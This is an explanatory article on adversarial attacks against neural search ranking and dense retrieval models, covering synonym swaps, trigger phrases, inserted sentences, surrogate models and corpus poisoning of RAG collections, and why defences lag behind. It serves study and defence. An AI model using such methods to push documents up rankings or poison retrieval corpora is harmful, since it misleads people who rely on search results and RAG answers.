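# Why defences against adversarial text lag behind attacks on search and retrieval models

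## How are text ranking models attacked, and what counts as a defence?

Text ranking is the task of ordering documents by how well they answer a query. Web search engines, shop catalogues, patent databases and medical libraries all use it. For decades the order depended mostly on which words a query and a document had in common. Since around 2019, neural networks have done much of the ranking, because they can match a question to an answer that uses different words. But a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can change its output sharply, and many people have a reason to look for such changes, since a higher place in search results brings more visitors.

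An adversarial document is one written or edited to make a model rank it higher than its relevance warrants. Researchers have published many methods for producing such documents, but far fewer defences that work against methods the defender did not anticipate.

### From query to ranked list

*Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes search as a two-stage pipeline. Suppose somebody types "how long does cooked rice keep" into an engine that searches MS MARCO, the usual test bed for this research, which contains 8.8 million web passages and real queries from Microsoft's Bing. Reading every passage with a large neural network for every query would take far too long, so a fast first stage picks out candidates, often 1,000 passages, and a slower model sorts them.

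The first stage usually runs on one of two methods. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It could easily miss a passage about leftover grains in the fridge. A dense retriever turns texts into vectors, that is, long lists of numbers. One encoder, E_q, maps the query to a vector, another, E_p, maps each passage, and the score is the inner product of the two:

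sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

The engine computes the passage vectors in advance, so at search time it only has to find the ones that lie nearest the query's.

The neural ranking model then processes the query and one candidate document together, as a single text, and outputs a relevance score f(q, d). It scores every candidate this way, and the engine sorts the list by score.

The standard measure of the result is MRR@10, or mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores one divided by the rank of its first relevant document, or zero if that document ranks below tenth, and MRR@10 is the average over all queries. If the first relevant documents for three queries rank 1st, 4th and 12th, the scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and MRR@10 is 1.25 / 3, or about 0.417. Many papers multiply by 100 and print 41.7. On that scale, Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against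 Neural Ranking Models*, measured 18.4 for BM25 alone on MS MARCO, and 39.5 after a fairly small neural ranking model reordered BM25's top 1,000 documents. Going back to word counting with BM25 would give up that large gain, so it is not much of an answer to the attacks.

The pipeline also constrains the attacker, because a neural ranking model scores only the documents that the first stage retrieves. An attack on the ranking model therefore works only if the document is already on the candidate list and stays there after the edit. Chen and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations of their attack, and the survey treats attacks on the whole pipeline as an open problem. Nearly all published success rates are for attacks on a single stage.

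### The attacker's problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PRADA*, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, state the goal compactly. Given a query q and a document d, find an edited version d′ such that

Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε

Rank 1 is the top of the list, so a smaller number is better. Sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning, in practice by comparing vectors from a sentence encoder, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Without the similarity condition, the attacker could trivially succeed by replacing d with a copy of the top result. The condition is meant to keep the changes from looking odd to a human reader, but it is only a rough proxy because two texts can score as nearly identical in meaning even when one has broken grammar.

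The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a change in each word's vector. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see the results. Wu and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the relevance scores from those who see only the order of the results, which is all that an ordinary search engine shows.

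Attackers who can't see inside a ranking model usually train a surrogate. They collect rankings from the target model, treat documents near the top as more relevant than those lower down, and train their own model to reproduce the order. They can compute the surrogate's gradients, and edits that fool the surrogate often fool the target too. On MS MARCO passages, the surrogate in *PRADA* reached an MRR@10 of 0.331, close to the target's 0.344. On the longer MS MARCO documents, the attack using the surrogate raised 96.7% of the documents it tried to promote, compared with 96.8% with full access to the target model. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the surrogate works alone, because PRADA also tests each swap against the target's real ranking and keeps only those that help.

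### What the attacks change

PRADA finds the individual words that most affect the surrogate model's score and replaces some of them with synonyms, changing about 4% of the words in a typical MS MARCO document.

The PAT attack, introduced in *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), adds a short trigger phrase, six words in the main experiments, to an otherwise unchanged passage, usually at the front. A language model helps choose words that read passably and seem to belong to the passage. *Order-Disorder* tested PAT on the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each query. Depending on the target model, 92% to 94% of these passages rose in the ranking, but only 15% to 22% reached the top 100.

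IDEM, the attack by Chen and colleagues, inserts a whole sentence into the document. A general-purpose language model writes candidate sentences that link the query to the document, and the method then picks the sentence and position that best combine relevance with a natural fit.

The papers chose different targets, so their headline numbers are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same 1,000 queries, with five documents per query from ranks 51 to 100, using a surrogate that imitated the target well. They also tried the crude method of pasting the query in front of the document. Perplexity in the table measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so a lower figure means more fluent prose. The original documents averaged 37.3.

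| Attack | Share that rose at all | Share that reached the top ten | Perplexity after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA (synonyms) | 77.9% | 3.5% | 94.4 |
| PAT (trigger phrase) | 89.6% | 30.6% | 50.9 |
| IDEM (inserted sentence) | 99.7% | 87.4% | 36.4 |
| Query pasted in front | 100% | 86.9% | 45.4 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their stated goal, so it means little unless readers know the goal. The first two columns are both called attack success, but PRADA's results differ greatly between them. The first column counts a climb from rank 90 to rank 85 as a success, though hardly any user would notice it.

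These results come from IDEM's developers testing rival methods. PRADA did better in its own paper, where 91.4% of passages rose, but that test used a different target model and different documents. The gap in the top-ten column is still too wide for that to fully explain. IDEM also depends less on a good surrogate. When Chen and colleagues trained the surrogate on rankings for only 200 queries, PAT's top-ten share fell from 30.6% to 8.5%, while IDEM's fell from 87.4% to 74.8%. Limiting how many queries a stranger can send to a search engine would therefore hamper PAT much more than IDEM.

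In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds new passages to the collection instead of altering an existing document d, so the similarity condition does not apply. The attack targets the first-stage dense retriever, using passages built so that their vectors lie close to those of many queries at once. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, measured success as the share of unseen test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appeared in the top 20. Adding 50 passages to a collection of about 2.7 million gave a success rate of 99.4% against Contriever, which is trained without human relevance labels, and 18.8% against DPR, which is trained on labelled question–passage pairs. With 500 passages, every single-vector retriever they tested failed on at least half the queries.

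Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the experiments and largely confirmed the results. They also cut the time to build one passage from four hours to fifteen minutes on the same hardware. But the attack was weaker against more recent retrievers, and it did poorly when the attacker had to use a surrogate model. Zhong and colleagues had already found that passages built for one retriever worked against a closely related one on fewer than 0.5% of queries. The alarming figures therefore apply to attackers with white-box access. That is a realistic worry when a company runs a retriever that anyone can download, but less so when the model is secret.

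The original attack also needs a sample of user queries and produces text that looks like gibberish. The attack in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) doesn't need queries. Its passages are still nonsensical, but their perplexity is closer to that of natural text, which makes them harder to filter out.

### Keyword stuffing and the spam filter

Keyword stuffing, the practice of filling a page with the words people search for, is about as old as web search, and it works on neural ranking models too. In the last row of the table, pasting in the query did about as well as the most sophisticated attack. In the *PRADA* experiments, repeating query words raised the rank of 99.5% of passages, more than PRADA did.

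Spam filters stop keyword stuffing by detecting unnatural concentrations of particular words. Wu and colleagues ran one such filter at seven levels of strictness. It caught 81.0% to 99.4% of the stuffed documents, but 7.1% to 19.2% of those altered by PRADA. Human judges rated 6% of the stuffed documents as normal, compared with 85% of PRADA's and 88% of the originals.

The preprint of *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an attack that a filter for repeated words would miss. A page about the government of Japan ranked 60th for a vaguely related query. Keyword stuffing raised it to 38th but left long runs of the same three words. PRADA raised it to 35th with substitutions such as "currently" for "today" and "helpful" for "useful". The substitutions also made Japan a "constitution monarchy", an error that such a filter would not detect.

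PAT is a less clear-cut case. Liu and colleagues tested it with the same kind of filter on 50 samples. At the loosest setting, the filter caught 28% of the pasted queries and 4% of the PAT triggers. At the strictest, it caught 98% and 86%. A defender could stop most PAT attacks with a strict enough setting. They warn that this may also flag more honest passages, but they did not count how many.

### What a defence has to do

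The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts defences into three families. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial documents, or on perturbed versions of its internal vectors, so that it learns to resist them. Detection leaves the ranking model unchanged and adds a filter that flags and removes suspicious documents. Certification provides a proof that no change within a stated limit, such as a fixed number of swapped words, can move a document into the top K results.

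To judge any of them one needs a standard, and the survey offers a formal one. Write R for ranking quality, measured for instance by MRR@10. A model f is robust to within δ if

|R(f; clean documents) − R(f; clean and adversarial documents)| ≤ δ

This captures part of what matters, but a useless model can satisfy it. An engine that sorted pages alphabetically by web address would be perfectly robust to any edit of their text. BM25 is a less extreme example. When Zhong and colleagues attacked it with corpus poisoning, the success rate was 0%, but in Chen and colleagues' tests on MS MARCO, its MRR@10 was less than half that of the neural ranking model. An effective defence therefore also has to preserve clean effectiveness, the quality of the ranking when nobody has manipulated anything. For a filter, that includes keeping honest documents.

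A defence also has to lower the attack success rate, measured against a stated attack goal. MRR@10 can miss a successful attack because it does not change if the relevant document stays at rank 1 while an advertisement climbs to rank 2. A defence may also keep adversarial documents out of the top ten but let them rise from rank 90 to rank 60. That is good enough for most users, but a paper that counts any rise as a successful attack would record the defence as a failure.

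The hardest requirement is that a defence hold against attacks it has not seen. Testing a defence against synonym swaps on more synonym swaps is useful, but it doesn't show whether the defence would withstand an inserted sentence. The spam filter, for example, does very well against the keyword stuffing it was designed for but lets most of PRADA's documents through. Adaptive attackers are harder still to defend against, because they know which defence is in place and design the attack around it, and anyone who stands to make money from a search result has good reason to do this.

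## How large is the gap, and is it shrinking?

Researchers have published far more attacks than defences for ranking models. For retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that a retriever has fetched, the two totals are now close. These totals are an incomplete measure of the gap, because dozens of defences can address one kind of attack while none address another, and because the totals don't measure how well the defences work.

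The gap between the number of attack and defence papers has narrowed, at least for RAG, but the gap in coverage is still wide. Attacks have also become much stronger since 2022. The most encouraging results for defenders come from newer ranking and retrieval models that weren't designed as defences.

### Counting papers

The survey by Liu and colleagues, published in November 2025, sorts attacks by target and method. Its headings cover 12 attacks on neural ranking models: four swap words, four add trigger text, two rely on prompts, and two combine edits of different sizes. They also cover five attacks on dense retrievers: three poison the collection, one plants a backdoor triggered by users' grammatical mistakes, and one uses odd character encodings that look normal on screen.

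There are five papers on defence, compared with these 17 attacks. Three are about adversarial training and one is about detection. The fifth introduced CertDR, a certification method, and appears under two headings because it also tested a simpler defence.

The count is rough. One of the 17 "attacks" raises a document's rank by improving its quality, which many site owners would consider legitimate. The count also leaves out the perplexity filters and grammar checkers listed under detection, which come from three papers mainly about attacks. Including those would bring the defences to eight, still fewer than half the attacks. The three defences that Liu and colleagues describe in any detail all protect ranking models, so the totals understate the gap for dense retrievers.

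In July 2023, Chen, He and colleagues described their paper, *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, as the "first-ever investigation into the defense of adversarial ranking attacks", but CertDR had appeared in September 2022. The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to a systematic study of detection, the paper's real subject. Four of IDEM's five developers wrote the paper, so they had every reason to know the field. If they could overlook or discount CertDR, there can't have been much defence work at the time.

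### Near parity in RAG, with holes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a very different balance in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They searched five scholarly databases for work published between May 2020 and April 2026, and selected 64 papers mainly about attacks, 56 mainly about defences and 15 mainly about evaluation.

This near-tie may reflect how the papers were chosen. After a language model screened the search results, 552 papers were eligible. Experts picked 132 of them, and three more came from following up references. A panel that wanted a balanced survey could have picked 64 and 56 papers even if the literature was lopsided. Xu and colleagues warn that their numbers show structural patterns and are not exact measurements of the field.

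The totals also combine two different problems. Some RAG attacks make the system give wrong answers or refuse to answer, while others extract private documents from it. Only the first kind resembles the ranking attacks. Going by how the survey places and describes each paper, 48 attacks manipulate answers and 16 extract data, while about 32 defences resist manipulation and 24 guard against leaks. The surplus of privacy defences makes the shortfall against manipulation look smaller in the totals than it is, at about two defences for every three attacks.

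Coverage looks worse still. Xu and colleagues recorded the point in the system where each attack or defence first acts:

| Where it acts | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| The collection, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| The retrieved text, before or while the model answers | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private data | 16 | 19 |

Almost two-thirds of the attacks begin by poisoning the collection, but only four defences act there. Two of those four trace a bad answer back to the passage responsible, so they help only after the answer has been given. The experts' selection could explain why there are 64 attacks and 56 defences, but it probably doesn't explain the ten-to-one ratio at the collection unless the experts passed over dozens of suitable defences.

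Still, "42 against 4" overstates the neglect. Many of the defences that act during or after retrieval are designed to catch poisoned passages, which do no harm if they aren't retrieved or the language model ignores them. But the passages stay in the collection, so a late filter has to catch them every time a query brings them up, and a single miss can be enough to cause a wrong answer. Many of these filters also look for abnormal text, while newer poisoned passages are fluent, a problem Xu and colleagues call the "signal mismatch".

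There are also few defences against attacks that work without knowing the queries in advance. In many RAG attacks, the attacker picks a question beforehand and plants passages that push a chosen answer to it. The corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues is broader, since its passages are retrieved for queries the attacker has never seen. Xu and colleagues count 31 attacks with this wider reach, including some that probe a system repeatedly to extract as much of its data as possible. They count two defences, both against leaks. DP-SynRAG replaces a private collection with a synthetic one, and SEAL-Tag limits what someone can piece together from a series of answers.

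Six of the 31 attacks extract data, and the other 25 manipulate results for unknown future queries. The selection contains no defence designed against this kind of manipulation.

Some existing defences might also work against attacks aimed at many queries. A filter that deletes gibberish will delete it however many queries the attacker had in mind. But when developers test a defence only on a fixed list of target questions, they have no evidence that it works for others. The gap of 31 to 2 is therefore partly due to a lack of testing, as well as a lack of defences.

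### From PRADA to CRAFT

Attacks have meanwhile become stronger. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, May 2026) makes it possible to compare several on the same test. It introduced CRAFT, an attack that inserts a sentence into a document and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned a large language model on inserted sentences that had already raised documents in the ranking, to teach it to write new ones. The attacker needs to see only the order of the results, not the scores.

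For each query, Bigdeli and colleagues attacked two groups of five documents from a candidate list of 1,000. The easier group had one document from each band of ten in ranks 51 to 100, and the harder group had the bottom five, ranks 996 to 1,000.

The table shows the share of documents that reached the top ten on MS MARCO. The first two results columns are for a small neural ranking model common in this research, and the last two are for RankZephyr, a much larger model.

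| Attack | Small model, easier | Small model, harder | RankZephyr, easier | RankZephyr, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 5.6% |

Against the small model, PRADA, which substitutes synonyms, lifted 1.2% of the easier documents into the top ten and none of the harder ones. CRAFT lifted 44.5% of the easier documents and 22.2% of the harder ones. Most of the progress on the easier documents came before CRAFT, when attackers went from changing or adding a few words to inserting whole sentences. EMPRA, an earlier sentence-inserting attack from Bigdeli's group, reached 43.5% on those documents, and CRAFT's lead of one percentage point is not statistically significant.

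CRAFT stands out on the harder documents, where it nearly doubled the previous best of 12.2%. AttChain, an attack that has a language model rewrite the document step by step, had set that record. Spam filters also flagged CRAFT's text less often than AttChain's.

These figures differ sharply from older ones. IDEM's 32.1% is far below the 87.4% its developers reported for the same small model and range of ranks.

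The choice of queries is part of the explanation. Bigdeli and colleagues started with 1,000 queries and looked for inserted sentences that brought an easier document into the top ten or a harder one into the top 50. They found such sentences for 875 queries and used 800 of those queries for training. The test set was the remaining 75 plus the 125 for which the search had failed. Those 125 made up an eighth of the original sample but five-eighths of the test set, which probably lowered the results of every attack in the table.

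Results on other queries support this. Bigdeli and colleagues also used two sets of 200 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, without filtering them in this way. On these queries, CRAFT lifted nearly 80% of the easier documents and more than half of the harder ones into the top ten, while PRADA lifted less than 2% of even the easier ones.

IDEM rose to between 60% and 64% on the easier TREC documents, still well short of 87.4%. PAT did no better than 3.6%, compared with 30.6% in the tests by IDEM's developers. Both attacks depend on a surrogate model, so a weaker surrogate may explain some of the remaining difference. The order of the attacks is more reliable than the exact percentages.

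Attackers can probably expect further gains. The table's results come from a version of CRAFT built on a 70-billion-parameter language model. A version built on a 32-billion-parameter model lifted 37.0% of the easier documents and 15.3% of the harder ones. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. But an attacker can switch to a better language model whenever one comes out, without paying to develop it.

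None of this measures how well published defences would hold up against CRAFT. Bigdeli and colleagues attacked five ranking models that had neither adversarial training nor a certificate. Their results show that attacks have improved against ordinary models. Showing that the gap in effectiveness had grown by the same amount would require running the same attacks against the defences.

### Do better models close the gap on their own?

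RankZephyr, the larger model in the table, has about seven billion parameters. It works through the candidate list in overlapping groups of 20 documents, putting each group in order rather than scoring documents one at a time.

CRAFT did much worse against it. The share of easier documents that reached the top ten fell from 44.5% to 19.0%, and the share of harder ones fell from 22.2% to 5.6%. On the TREC queries the shares were higher, about 41% and 23.5%, but still roughly half or less of what CRAFT achieved against the small model.

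This was a transfer test, because CRAFT was trained on the small model's rankings and never on RankZephyr's. That alone can't explain the drop, since CRAFT wasn't trained on DistilRoBERTa or ELECTRA either, and it lifted 43.1% of the easier documents on both. But those two are small models that score one document at a time, much like the model CRAFT was trained against. RankZephyr may be more robust to the attack, or it may just be less similar to that model. To find out, someone would have to train CRAFT on RankZephyr's rankings. The small model also determined which documents counted as easier or harder, and RankZephyr may have ranked some of them quite differently before the attack.

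Taken at face value, the improvement is useful but limited. Suppose a search engine replaces the small model with RankZephyr while attackers move from IDEM to CRAFT. The share of easier documents reaching the top ten falls from 32.1% to 19.0%. If the attackers had been using PRADA instead of IDEM before the change, the share would rise from 1.2% to 19.0%. RankZephyr also costs far more to run per query than a small model.

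The evidence for dense retrievers covers more models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. With white-box access, they used an optimised version of the corpus poisoning attack by Zhong and colleagues to add 50 adversarial passages to each collection. Like Zhong and colleagues, they measured success by the share of unseen queries with an adversarial passage in the top 20. They averaged the results over five runs. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from more than one page.

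| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older type) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older type) | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever is an unusually weak baseline, which makes all the newer models look excellent by comparison. It compares vectors by their inner product, so an attacker can make a passage score highly by giving it a very long vector. Zhong and colleagues measured a rate of 18.8% for DPR, another older retriever, which is about the same as DIVER's rate on Natural Questions. The best new retrievers are clearly harder to poison than the old ones, but the average new retriever is a more modest improvement.

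Larger models seem to resist attacks better. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion. On Natural Questions, though, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the largest. Training for complex reasoning made no consistent difference. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed all had such training, but their results differ widely.

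GTE's row of zeros is the most striking result, and nobody can explain it, because GTE's developers have not published the details of its training. Li and colleagues tested two possible explanations on the smallest Qwen3 model. They trained it to spread its document vectors more evenly, since retrievers with tightly bunched vectors had been easier to poison on MS MARCO. In a separate experiment, they let it read text in both directions, as GTE does. Neither change made it consistently more robust, although they tested the spread-out vectors only against typos and reworded queries, not against poisoning. GTE's zeros are encouraging, but this attack may be bad at finding passages that would fool GTE, and a different one might find them.

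The attack hardly worked without access to the target model. Li and colleagues tried the passages built for each retriever on every other retriever, and the success rate stayed below 1% for every pair. They did not test attacks that use a surrogate of the target, because good surrogates of such large models are expensive to train.

Resistance to these nonsensical passages also doesn't carry over to fluent text. The largest Qwen3 retriever ranked an adversarial passage in its top 20 for only 0.3% of MS MARCO queries. But when Bigdeli and colleagues used the smallest Qwen3 retriever to reorder candidate lists, CRAFT lifted 27.6% of the easier documents into the top ten without having been trained against that model. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in size and CRAFT's task was easier, since it promoted documents that were already candidates for known queries. Still, someone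 who chose Qwen3 for its resistance to corpus poisoning would also need a defence against inserted sentences.

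## Why is text harder to defend than images?

Most standard defences against adversarial inputs come from research on image classifiers. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so image defenders can set a small numerical limit on which changes count and use gradients to find something close to the worst change within that limit. Text ranking has no good equivalent of these. That explains only part of the gap between attacks and defences, because the same obstacles also hinder attackers, who have found ways around them that are of little use to defenders.

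### What image defenders have

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos, stores each photo as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers usually let the attacker change each number by at most 8, a limit they write as 8/255. Few people would notice such a change, so the correct label stays the same.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training objective around a limit of this kind:

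min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of all changes within the limit. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse, and θ is the network's parameters. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change that does the most damage, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing parameters so that even this change does little damage.

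Nobody can try every δ, but the gradient offers a short cut:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For each of the 3,072 numbers, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker changes each number by ε, the limit, in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

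Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that other attackers who rely on gradients won't do much better, so a defender who trains against PGD is training against something near the worst case. It doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst change, and they accepted that rare, much worse ones might exist.

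Even with these advantages, image defence is far from solved. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for one of the best later defences at the 8/255 limit. In *Position*, an essay on slow progress in the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved. They add that resisting small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for security. An attacker can ignore the limit by rotating the picture, for example.

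The limit's clearest benefit is making defences comparable. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on a public leaderboard of 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, all tested against the same four attacks at 8/255. Papers on ranking attacks often define success differently.

### A word cannot move slightly

A neural ranking model also works with numbers, and one can compute gradients for its word vectors, but it is hard to turn a changed vector back into text. BERT, the language model that many neural ranking models are built on, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments, each a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Nearly all of that space is empty, so a small step away from the vector for "rice" lands on a point that corresponds to no word, and the nearest word is usually still "rice".

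In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) allowed word vectors to shift only towards existing words, so each shift suggested a readable substitution. A defender can instead train on the shifted vectors themselves, but the model then learns to resist inputs that nobody could type.

Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem when developing PRADA, the synonym attack. They used PGD to work out how the vectors of important words should shift, but left out the step that keeps the shift small because the attack did poorly with it. When they replaced each important word with the real word nearest the shifted vector, instead of choosing among synonyms, the share of MS MARCO passages that rose in the ranking fell from 91.4% to 47.8%. The difficulty of turning vectors back into words explains only part of this drop, because this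 version also skipped the check of each swap against the target's real ranking.

### Counting the possible edits

The average MS MARCO passage has 58 words. Suppose an attacker may replace any three of them. The number of ways to choose the positions is

(58 × 57 × 56) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 30,856

If there are 30,856 ways to choose which three words to replace, and each word has ten acceptable synonyms, an attacker can produce 30,856 × 10³, or about 31 million, different passages. If the attacker can use any of 30,000 words, the total is 30,856 × 30,000³, or about 8 × 10¹⁷.

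A ranking model that scores 10,000 passages a second would need about 51 minutes to check every synonym version of one passage for one query, and five weeks to do so for all 1,000 documents on a candidate list. If any words could be substituted, not just synonyms, checking one passage would take 2.6 million years.

An attacker needs only one version that works, so the defender has to rule out all of them. A defence that stopped all but one in a million of the synonym versions would still let about 31 through.

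Neighbouring images tend to get similar scores, so a single gradient calculation gives an attacker information about a huge number of them at once. Text has no intermediate steps between one word and another. The gradient at "keep" describes the effect of a tiny shift, and using it to predict the effect of replacing "keep" with "last" is guesswork. The size of the search space doesn't separate text from images, and image attackers also need just one success. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photo can take about 17 values within the 8/255 limit, which gives 17³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 3,700 digits.

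### No agreed measure of a small change

Defenders also need to decide which edits belong in S. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists two basic problems, the lack of a clear distance between two texts and the lack of a usable gradient. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) treats the missing distance as especially serious for language, where small edits can easily change the meaning.

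Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never truly indistinguishable. They split "imperceptible" into four conditions: the edit should keep the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters and not look like tampering. An edit can meet one condition and fail another. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters a single word but reverses the meaning. A line full of misspellings may keep its meaning but look tampered with.

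Morris and colleagues examined two synonym attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. When they tightened TextFooler's similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from a lenient definition of a synonym. That definition had also made TextFooler seem the stronger attack, but under equal limits GeneticAttack had the better search method.

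Later work shows the same disagreement between automatic scores and people. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that detect false claims. On the fact-checking task, their edits to fool the toughest classifier scored 0.84 out of 1 for similarity in meaning and 0.97 for similarity in characters. Human judges, who saw mostly edits of this kind, rated only 7% as preserving the original meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as nonsense. The method chose replacement words that fitted the sentence, which antonyms often do.

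The gap between similarity scores and human judgements is smaller for PRADA but still there. Its edited MS MARCO documents were on average 95.2% similar to the originals, but human judges gave them 1.37 for consistency of meaning, where 1 meant partly consistent and 2 fully consistent. Even the keyword-stuffed documents, which almost every judge recognised as tampered with, had a similarity of 87.9%.

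Negation causes some of the worst errors. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Nine recent embedding models, which turn texts into vectors to compare their meaning, gave the paraphrase similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. None rated the paraphrase as closer. This example was unusually bad; across a large set of sentence pairs that people considered near-equivalent, the models rated the paraphrase as closer about 77% of the time. But a measure that rates the opposite meaning as closer in almost a quarter of cases is a poor basis for a security limit.

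Ranking models have the same weakness. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query matching each document. A model passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing gives 25%. Of 16 dense retrievers, 15 scored below that, mainly because they tend to prefer the same document for both queries. The best system, a language model that reorders lists of results, scored 77.3%, compared with 100% for people. Current language models would probably do better, but running one on every list takes a lot of computation. In the meantime, someone can reverse a medical page's advice by inserting "not" without the page losing its place in the results.

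Researchers have responded by using more measures. *LBA* (2026), a recent attack on text classifiers, comes with four automatic scores for similarity and fluency and two from a language-model judge. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewrites text while trying to preserve its meaning, combines a language-model judge with a count of changed characters. Its documentation says these scores describe fidelity but don't guarantee it. A better judge would help but wouldn't settle every case, because people sometimes disagree about whether two sentences mean the same thing, as *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes.

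Suppose a search company protects its ranking model against every edit that scores at least 0.9 on BERTScore, a common similarity measure. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that the score can stay high when an adjective is swapped for its antonym, so the protected set would include edits that reverse a document's meaning. It would also leave out many successful attacks. In the data that Bigdeli and colleagues collected to train CRAFT, documents with an inserted sentence averaged 0.88 in the easier group and 0.85 in the harder one.

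### When an edit deserves a better rank

A photo of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a photo of a cat, so the defender knows the right answer. Editing a document can change how relevant it is, which makes the right answer less certain.

A food blogger adds the sentence "Cooked rice keeps for a few days in the fridge" to a page about leftovers. The page now answers the query "how long does cooked rice keep" and should rank higher. A shop adds the same sentence to an advertisement for rice cookers, only to attract visitors. The ranking model processes the same added words in both cases, and they make even the advertisement somewhat more useful to the person searching.

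Liu and colleagues distinguish "white-hat" search optimisation, which improves pages in good faith and within the search engine's rules, from "black-hat" optimisation, which exploits the engine's weaknesses. The distinction depends on intentions and rules, which don't appear in the text that the model scores. A defender could train a model to ignore inserted sentences that match the query, but the model would then also ignore such sentences when a blogger added them in good faith to improve a page.

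Published success rates mostly count changes in rank without measuring whether the edit made the document more relevant. Some "successful attacks" may therefore be reasonable changes in ranking. This is less plausible for large jumps, because one new sentence will rarely make a page ranked 998th out of 1,000 relevant enough for the top ten.

### How attackers got around the problem

Attackers also have to search through separate words without a reliable gradient. Rando and colleagues describe how this has changed research on attacks. Automatic attacks consistently beat people at finding the worst inputs for image classifiers, but people were still beating automatic methods at getting past chatbots' safeguards. Some of those methods worked little better than random search.

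In ranking, the first way around this was the surrogate model, which gives an outsider approximate gradients. But PRADA's results suggest that gradients contribute little to the attack's success. When Wu and colleagues replaced the calculated shifts in the word vectors with random ones and kept the rest of the attack, the share of passages that moved up the ranking dropped only from 91.4% to 90.2%. Most of the attack's success came from testing each swap against the real ranking and from the list of synonyms, which narrowed the search enough to make it practical.

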